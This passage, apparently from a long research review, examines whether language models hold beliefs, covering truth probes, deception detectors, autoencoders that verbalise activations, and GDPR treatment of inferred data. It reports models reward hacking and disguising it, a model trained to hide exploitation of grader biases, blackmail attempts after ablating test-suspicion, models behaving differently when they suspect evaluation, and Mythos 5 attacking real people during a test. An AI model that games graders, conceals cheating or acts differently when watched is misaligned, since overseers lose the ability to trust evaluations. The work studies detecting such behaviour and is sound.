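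- Coherence: the readings roughly obey logic and probability, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to sentences built with "and", "or" and "not".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the marker works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the marker, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

If $c(A)$ is the degree of belief that a probe reads for a sentence $A$, coherence requires, among other things, that

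$$c(\text{not } A) = 1 - c(A) \qquad c(A \text{ and } B) \le c(A)$$

If the reading for "Paris is in France" is 0.9, the reading for "Paris is not in France" should be 0.1. The reading for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should be no higher than 0.9.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because beliefs should help explain why language models do so well, and mostly false ones would not. They compare the task to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, where we start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. The test questions must be equally obvious, which rules out "humans have free will" and most claims in economics. But on obvious questions, true statements are also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, so accuracy doesn't separate these properties. Coherence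 doesn't separate them either, as the problems with contrast-consistent search suggest.

Uniformity is the least convincing as a condition on belief itself. A model that marked truths about cities in one place and truths about numbers in another might still use both markers exactly as people use beliefs, though the markers would be harder for us to find. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and allow that such a model would have beliefs in some sense.

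### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Their data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not fix this. Contrast-consistent search was also fragile when they tested it on negations.

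An example shows how a probe can fail in this way. Suppose the activation for a sentence contains two numbers. The first is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the sentence would be true without the word "not", and −1 if it would be false.

| Sentence | True as written | True without "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | −1 | −2 |
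| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A probe that adds the two numbers classifies every sentence without "not" correctly, so training on such sentences doesn't favor the number that tracks truth over the other one. On negated sentences, the probe does no better than chance. If the other number were twice as large, the probe would get every negated sentence wrong.

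Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler gave much the same explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). In several language models, they found one direction for truth and another that reverses when a statement is negated, and they separated the two by training on both affirmative and negated statements. Marks and Tegmark had already found that the direction that best separates true from false statements about cities changes when the statements are negated. Herrmann and Levinstein count that difference as weak evidence against uniformity, but it may only mean that the probes mixed truth with something else.

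In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions with linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training on more varied data seemed to make these directions consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, which matters because a state that marks both a sentence and its negation as true can't be guiding the model as a single belief would.

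Most tests of use are still narrow. Marks and Tegmark, for example, asked a model whether a statement was true, altered the direction thought to mark truth, and checked whether the model became less likely to answer correctly. A direction that only affects whether the model says "True" could pass that test. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better test, in which a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should recommend the newspaper. The recommendation would then change because of what the state is about, in a task that never mentions truth.

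### Why language models may be harder to interpret than animals

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers can yet tell what a model believes in the cases that matter most for safety. They are interested in strategic deception, which means trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. To test a detector for it, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The label depends on what the model believes and wants, and the argument that this is hard to establish goes roughly as follows:

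1. A system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief.
2. What an agent does depends on its beliefs and its desires together, so inferring a belief from behaviour requires some idea of what the agent wants.
3. We have good guesses about what animals want, such as food, safety and mates. We don't know what drives a language model has, if any.
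4. To check a belief, we also need to see what the agent does in other situations while the belief stays the same. Describing a new situation to a language model may change its belief, or lead it to play a part.
5. People can give themselves away by acting against what they say. In a conversation, a model's statements are its only actions, so if two of them conflict, neither is obviously what it believes.
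6. Conversation alone therefore often fails to settle what a model believes, and whether it is deceiving anyone.

A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned that whining opens doors, or it may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet. Watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical would help us tell which explanation is right, because we know roughly what the dog wants and the owner's scepticism doesn't change that.

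When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen unless they gave it convincing evidence or used prompts close to a jailbreak. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and in role-playing scenarios from a test of honesty, "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen changed its belief, so its claim to be Qwen was a mistake and not a lie. That may be right, but a model that followed its prompt very faithfully could behave the same way. It would help to know whether an internal state representing its identity as Gemini remained after the instruction and still affected other answers.

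Even a correctly labelled example might not contain an internal state for a detector to find. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can exploit this pattern even though the program needs no internal feature for it. They don't think language models work quite like this, and they consider the obstacles serious but not insurmountable.

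### One degree of belief behind many answers

The premise about unknown desires is weaker when researchers can give the model a goal. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with results to predict. For each case they asked for 16 separate outputs, of which three were judgments of probability and 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For decision $j$, they assumed that

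$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z) \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here $a_j = 1$ means deciding "yes", and the logit of a probability $p$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every patient, so only $z$ can explain why the model treats one patient differently from another. If the model's answers about a patient were largely unrelated, no value of $z$ would predict them.

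Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from the probability judgments and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Some of the decisions came with an explicit goal. Suppose a bet wins $r$ points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If $z$ is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when $rz > 1 - z$, that is, when $z$ is above $1/(r+1)$, which is one third if $r$ is 2. The researchers also posed the same problem by stating the threshold directly, and by penalizing a missed case twice as much as a false alarm. The strongest models came closest to switching decisions at the right point in all three versions.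 Weaker ones often needed more confidence to bet than to make an equivalent decision. So researchers can sometimes give a capable model a goal and infer its belief from its decisions.

A short program that calculates a patient's risk and compares it with a threshold would pass the same test. By the definition in the deception argument, that program has a belief about the patient, which some will see as a reason to reject the definition. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Their models also had no reason to mislead anyone, so the tests provide little evidence about beliefs that a model is trying to hide.

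A model's beliefs can depend on context. When two models reasoned about the same case several times before giving a probability, about half of the variation in their answers depended on which reasoning they had written. It may therefore be better to attribute such a belief to the model in a particular conversation than to its weights. But it is normal for a believer to change its mind after further reasoning, and less worrying than changing it because someone reworded the question.

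In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) answers the worry about instability differently. If a model's answer to a question varies with the prompt, the model may have no definite belief about it, as people sometimes don't. It could still have beliefs about questions it answers consistently, including those it consistently gets wrong. To address the lack of actions in conversation, Smith and colleagues themselves suggest studying software agents. If an agent calls a file useless but backs it up before deleting it, the backup is some evidence that the agent believes the file might be needed.

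### Whether these states can be beliefs at all

Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to behave in ways that the belief would best explain. Representationalists also require an internal representation with the right content and role. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models could have beliefs on either view. They divide the question into whether models represent the world and whether models have stable dispositions to act.

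They consider the evidence for representation strong. Some of the models' internal states carry information, affect outputs and support familiar patterns of reasoning, and some mirror the structure of what they represent, such as colours and directions. Training also selects for useful states, which matters to philosophers who think that a representation gets its content from the process that selected it. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common objection that models only learn to predict the next word, because it confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving descendants, and people still track the truth about many things.

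Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that a model has dispositions to act. Its outputs would have to be stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals, and they find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. The later results on betting and kidney disease strengthen the case for such dispositions, but only in single decisions, not long plans.

Interpretationism also needs some standard of rationality because, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, bizarre enough beliefs and preferences can make sense of any behaviour. A model that answers that Paris is in Spain may believe it, or it may know the right answer and want to give a wrong one. Unless we expect beliefs to fit together and to suit the believer's goals, attributing them doesn't explain behaviour.

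### Reading attitudes from the inside

Chalmers wants researchers to identify a model's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside, and not just its concepts. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the full proposition, we would need to know whether the model believes it, wants it to be true or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", in which a second system would list an AI's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

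He expects this to take evidence about both what information a state carries and how the system uses it. He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those the system has only in the sense that something could activate them, much like the division between activations and weights. A log of active attitudes might have no entry about getting the queen out early, even if that description accurately predicted how Dennett's chess program played.

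Existing tools do only part of this. Sparse autoencoders can list active concepts without anyone choosing them in advance, but they don't show how the concepts combine. Feng and colleagues, whose work Chalmers discusses, trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to detect which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only if they are of a kind the researchers chose beforehand.

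It may be harder to tell whether a model believes something than to tell what it represents. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked about Anna and "red" when asked about the world. But they seem to hold both colours in the same kind of internal slot, and a separate mechanism selects which one to read. Moving the slot's content from one kind of question to the other shifted the answer 87–95% of the way in three models. So a probe that found "blue" in the slot would not show whether the model believes the cup is blue or is only keeping track of Anna's mistake.

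Chalmers avoids the dispute about whether AI systems have minds by allowing generalised attitudes, which a system can have without a mind. In this generalised sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This is reasonable for predicting a system, but it leaves open what a belief has that the thermostat's state lacks.

### When a model misjudges its own reasons

Beliefs might differ from other internal states in that believers can say what they believe. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how well models can report the priorities behind their choices. Models chose between two options and named the attribute that mattered most. The options might be two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes. The researchers used earlier choices to estimate how much weight each attribute carried.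 If efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and the chosen drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, then efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety 2. Safety is therefore the main driver of the choice, even if the model named efficacy.

The estimated weights predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute the model named was the main influence only 61% of the time, ranging from 37% to 85% across models and subjects. Some of the mismatch may be due to errors in the estimates, which got a fifth of the choices wrong. Still, the models seem to have fairly stable priorities that they can only partly report. Freedman and Toni call these "superficial beliefs" because the case for them rests on patterns in outward behaviour.

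A model's conclusions can also conflict with its judgment of them. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) imagines an agent that examines some code and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit it. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that the belief isn't justified.

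Agolli distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses to decide which conclusions to keep, and the information available to its self-assessment. The agent might keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects because it is using signs of sound reasoning that the self-assessment can't access. So this conflict doesn't show that the conclusion is not a belief, and training the agent to remove such conflicts could teach it to approve whatever it already thinks. A better test is whether the conclusion still guides the agent's other behavior, for example whether the agent goes on to recommend a repair.

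### What belief requires beyond causal use

Animals plausibly have beliefs they can't report, so reportability is probably too strict a condition. Stich's other mark of belief, that it combines freely with other beliefs, is more useful for networks. To meet this condition, the same content should serve many purposes and cohere with the system's other contents.

The character count that a model uses to break lines meets neither criterion as long as that is its only use. The left-right axis in X's recommender comes only slightly closer. No one has shown that the system can combine "this user is conservative" with another fact to reach a new conclusion. It could therefore profile users accurately, and with real consequences, without believing anything about them.

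Language models are a more mixed case. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited GPT-J, an open language model, to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the edit affected more than that one sentence. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower", as someone who believed the tower was in Rome would. The edit seems to have produced something between a habit of speech and a belief. Swapping "France" for "China" in Anthropic's models came closer to what belief requires, because it changed the answers to several kinds of question, though such swaps often failed.

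Researchers could adapt Stich's example about Chomsky to test whether a content combines with new information. They could give a model a prompt that states that a museum is free today for residents of Texas and asks whether someone from Dallas has to pay. If the model answers no, and replacing its internal state for Texas with the one for California changes the answer to yes, then the state has combined with a rule that was new to the model. The more such rules the state combines with, the stronger the case for calling it part of a belief that Dallas is in Texas.

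## Unspoken suspicion of being tested and unspoken recognition of cheating

Researchers can use a map to check the claim that a model worked out Texas, but they have no such check for the claim that a model suspected a test, or knew it was cheating, without writing so. Nobody planted these states, and the model's own statements may not reflect them. In May 2026, Anthropic reported unspoken suspicion in its model Claude Opus 4.6. In September, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, made the claim about cheating in its title.

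Unverbalized evaluation awareness refers to internal signs that a model takes itself to be in a test when its text doesn't mention this. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* had already shown that linear probes can separate test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. But Devbunova's results with rewritten prompts showed that such a probe may detect only format. A probe is also limited to the property that researchers trained it on, whereas the tool used for the claim about Opus 4.6 produces free text.

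### How a natural language autoencoder works

The tool comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of it, at most about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat{h}$. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

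$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with more reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

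This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To start them off in ordinary English, the researchers first trained both on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Later they looked for signs of a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

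A bigger worry is that the verbalizer may make inferences of its own. Like the decoder that looks up Dallas in an atlas, it can draw on knowledge that isn't in the activation. Given an activation that encodes a suspiciously neat story, it could conclude that the story is a test even if the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they expect the verbalizer to make fewer such inferences than a model that reads the whole text, because it receives only one activation. That should help, although one activation can carry a good deal of information about the text before it.

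### Invented details and independent checks

Some descriptions contain plain errors. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. To study these errors, the researchers ran the autoencoder on ordinary texts and had a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, check the descriptions' claims about each text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the description named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the text, and they were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning.

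Repetition helps to identify the true claims. The researchers described the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. Reconstruction error is less helpful. Deleting a true claim from a description made the rebuilt activation worse, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to settle whether any single claim was true. Deleting a false claim also did more damage if the claim was related to the text, presumably because a claim that names the wrong king can still tell the reconstructor which dynasty the text is about.

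These checks apply to claims about the text, which anyone can read, but may not work for claims about what the model suspects. If the verbalizer tends to interpret a certain kind of scene as a test, it will probably do so at many tokens in a row, and "this looks like a test" is the kind of broad theme that the researchers advise readers to trust.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a related tool, the oracle lens, whose reconstructor is trained in advance and held fixed. Because the reconstructor can't adapt to a verbalizer's inventions, the researchers suspect that the oracle lens produces fewer of them, but it captures much less of the activation.

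Sometimes the evidence to check a description turns up later. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before any plausible clue in the message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They then found such examples.

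In another test, Anthropic knew the hidden motive in advance, because it had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the automated graders used in training and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor without access to the training data found this motive 12–15% of the time with an autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. This supports the method, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have drawn on information about those biases stored in its own weights as well as on the activation it was describing.

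### Raising and lowering the suspicion

Since nobody can observe what Opus 4.6 believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect how likely it was to suspect a test, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They sampled 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and produced a description for each token. A model graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. A separate grader looked for suspicion in what Opus 4.6 wrote.

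They varied the conditions in three ways:

- **Tests or real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with transcripts of real use.
- **Steering.** They added or subtracted a direction obtained by comparing a prompt that says the model is undergoing testing with a matched prompt that doesn't.
- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests.

The rate of awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those Opus 4.6 never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, and 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. Two of 50 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were flagged, but both were conversations about designing evaluations rather than tests of the model.

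The same confusion between a topic and a belief could affect the evaluations. One description that counted as awareness read "Consistent with swebench task format". A programmer could notice that a bug report resembles a well-known benchmark and still believe it came from a real customer. A model could reasonably infer from the format that it was being tested, but it is hard to show that it did so and didn't merely recognise the format.

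Rewriting the prompts doesn't resolve this, because it made the requests more believable and removed the benchmark's format at the same time. In one case, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab and wanted help with it. Across the 11 evaluations, the rate of awareness stayed the same or fell, and some of the differences were small enough to be noise. Putting real users' problems into a benchmark's format would help separate the effect of believability from the effect of format.

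Steering is the better test because the prompt stays the same, so the verbalizer can't get the suspicion from a change in wording. In all six evaluations where the researchers tried both adding and subtracting the direction, adding it raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate, even where Opus 4.6 never voiced suspicion. The descriptions therefore respond to something inside the model. But the direction comes from a prompt that mentions testing, so it might add the topic of testing without the belief "I am being tested".

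The percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough. If the grader wrongly flagged each description with probability $p$, independently of the others, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

An error rate of only 0.5% per description would flag about 22% of transcripts. Few real conversations are flagged, so errors on them must be much rarer than 0.5%, but errors might be more common on text that resembles a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the rule is arbitrary and that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the rates only for comparison.

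The method can also miss suspicion. In a well-known test of whether a model will resort to blackmail, the model learns that an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut it down. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and voiced no suspicion, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across the whole test, however, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own text did. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens of a response thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right next to a stated suspicion showed none. A lack of suspicion in the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

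### Editing a description to change the output

A description that captures something the model uses should also give researchers a way to change what the model does. In the rhyme about the carrot, the first line ends in "grab it", and Opus 4.6 ends the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the second line begins, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two results, they then changed the activation at the line break to

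$$h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At sufficient strength the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did consistently produce "mouse" on the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning. As the researchers point out, adding a direction built from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse".

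A second experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt contained a short piece of code that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at the end of the code and added the resulting direction at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random direction, and it still always answered with a number. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" doesn't favour any particular number, so the edit must have affected something earlier than the choice of a word.

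Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. It may have, but without the system prompt Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number, as asked, so an edit that only weakened the information about the reward would have had the same result. A stricter test would have the user ask for any number at all. The model should then choose odd numbers if it now believed that even ones carried a penalty, but should have no reason to prefer them if it had merely lost track of the reward. The behaviour also changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

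### Suppressing the signs that a scenario is fake

The most direct evidence that suspicion affects behaviour comes from the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation inclines a model to say. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still reading a version of the blackmail scenario. The researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

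| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

After the removal, the model's reasoning changed as one would predict if it had lost its suspicion, which suggests that its bad behaviour wasn't just the result of general damage. The unaltered model typically began by identifying the situation as a test of its ethics. The altered model treated the shutdown as real, and in a minority of runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option. In most runs it still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. The Jacobian-lens researchers conclude that suspicion was one cause of the good behaviour but not the only one.

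The result is weaker evidence about unspoken suspicion, because the unaltered model usually wrote its suspicion down. Once the model has written "this is a test" in its reasoning, later steps can use it as a premise, so removing the directions may have worked mainly by keeping the model from writing that sentence. Researchers could test whether unspoken suspicion has the same effect by repeating the removal on runs in which the model acts without writing any reasoning first.

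### Figures for newer models

In November 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of measurement for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the share of transcripts at or above that score:

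| Model | Share of audit transcripts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 |

These figures aren't comparable with the 26% for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which came from other transcripts and another method. The scale also sets a higher standard, since a judge using it must decide whether the awareness shaped a choice. The judge may not be able to tell, because a suspicion can come before a choice without affecting it. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did, in what direction or by how much, and readers need that information to decide how far to trust the rest of the audit.

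A quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some evidence of how much a model's behavior changes when it is told it is being tested. The experiment used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the prompt, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures how agents behave. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

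If Fable 5.2 had already been sure it was being tested, the extra line should have changed little. So in many of the runs without the line, it probably either didn't suspect a test or didn't act on the suspicion. The line may also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. A line that asked for honest work without mentioning a test would help tell these explanations apart.

Asking the model what it believes doesn't give a reliable answer to check against either, since it may work out its answer only when asked, or answer dishonestly. Its beliefs may also fail to match its actions. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often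 reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Its written reasoning and its direct answers point to different beliefs.

### Whether a model knows that it is cheating

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded to score well without doing what the task was meant to require. Sometimes the behaviour suggests that the model recognises that it is doing this. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The autoencoder's descriptions portray the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The false label supports this reading, because it served no purpose in the task. However, a model could also have learned to add reassuring labels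 because they had earned rewards before, without representing any grader.

Words about deception can appear in a readout for reasons other than a plan to deceive. When a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The readout's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. An independent method suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. In a similar case, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the tool returned the wrong result. The researchers attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

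Goodfire has evidence from many more cases. It tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. Its examples range from reasoning about hidden tests to copying a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem independently. A model can reproduce a memorised solution without recognising that it is copying, so even a correct count of hacks doesn't show how often the models recognised that they were hacking.

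To find an internal signal, Goodfire used simple, artificial examples of code and took a difference in means. If one set of examples involves cheating and the other doesn't, the direction is

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{cheating}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}}$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over one set. Probes for this signal caught hacks that another model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning, and they worked well beyond the data used to train them.

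To show that the signal is a real concept and not a chance correlation, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate it most. One is about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use. Another describes a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the maps. Neither is about code like that in the artificial examples, so the signal is unlikely to track only a quirk of those examples.

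But both texts describe cheating by someone else. They suggest that the direction represents gaming a measure, whoever does it, much as the flagged Claude Code sessions were about testing but were not tests themselves. To know that it is cheating, a model must apply the concept to its own current action. A signal during the model's own hacks is some evidence that it does, but the signal could also come from the code it is reading, as it would if the model were reviewing another programmer's shortcut. Goodfire puts "know" in quotation marks in the text, though not in the title. Given the evidence from the probes and the matching texts, it is safer to say that these models represent signs of cheating while they cheat.

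That is enough for the uses Goodfire has in mind, such as pausing a run when the signal appears, or finding and repairing tasks that can't be solved honestly. These interventions act on the training process and would work even if the model never used the signal. To justify the word "know", researchers would need to change the signal during a hack and measure more than the rate of cheating, because that rate could also change if the signal were only an urge to take shortcuts. If the signal is the model's recognition of what it is doing, weakening it should make the model less likely to hide the cheating and more likely to describe the shortcut as a proper solution when asked.

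## When data protection law treats an internal inference as processing

Regulators have to decide whether the law applies to a recommender that orders people by their politics, even though researchers can leave open whether a model "knows" that it is cheating. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this decision easier in one respect, because it applies to the personal data an organisation processes whether or not any system knows or believes anything about the people concerned.

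### Personal data, processing and special categories

Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Processing is any operation on that data, such as storing, retrieving, using or combining it. Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

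A forward pass on someone's personal data is processing, whatever the network infers. If a user tells a chatbot "I live in Dallas", the model's internal representation of Texas is arguably information about that user too. This makes little legal difference, because the GDPR gives no special protection to information about which state someone lives in.

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data "revealing" political opinions, racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The prohibition also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. It has ten exceptions, including explicit consent and data that people have manifestly made public themselves. X's recommender clearly processes personal data, so the difficult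 question is whether those data reveal political opinions.

### What the Court of Justice has decided

The leading case comes from Lithuania, where an ethics commission published declarations of private interests online, including the names of spouses and partners. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that publishing such names is processing special category data. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reports that the Court extended Article 9 to any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

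According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court declined to read "concerning" in Article 9 more narrowly than "revealing", because doing so would treat some kinds of sensitive data differently from others and would not fit the GDPR as a whole. Since the article refers to data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" sexual orientation, one could argue that "concerning" requires a more direct link.

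Two later rulings, which the law firm Baker McKenzie summarises, went further. In a 2023 ruling on Meta (C-252/21), the Court considered data on people's visits to websites and apps, some of them about health or religion. It held that such data can be sensitive even if the company doesn't intend to process sensitive data, and even if the information revealed is wrong. The 2024 Lindenapotheke ruling (C-21/23) concerned online orders for non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. The Court held that an order can reveal information about the customer's health, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

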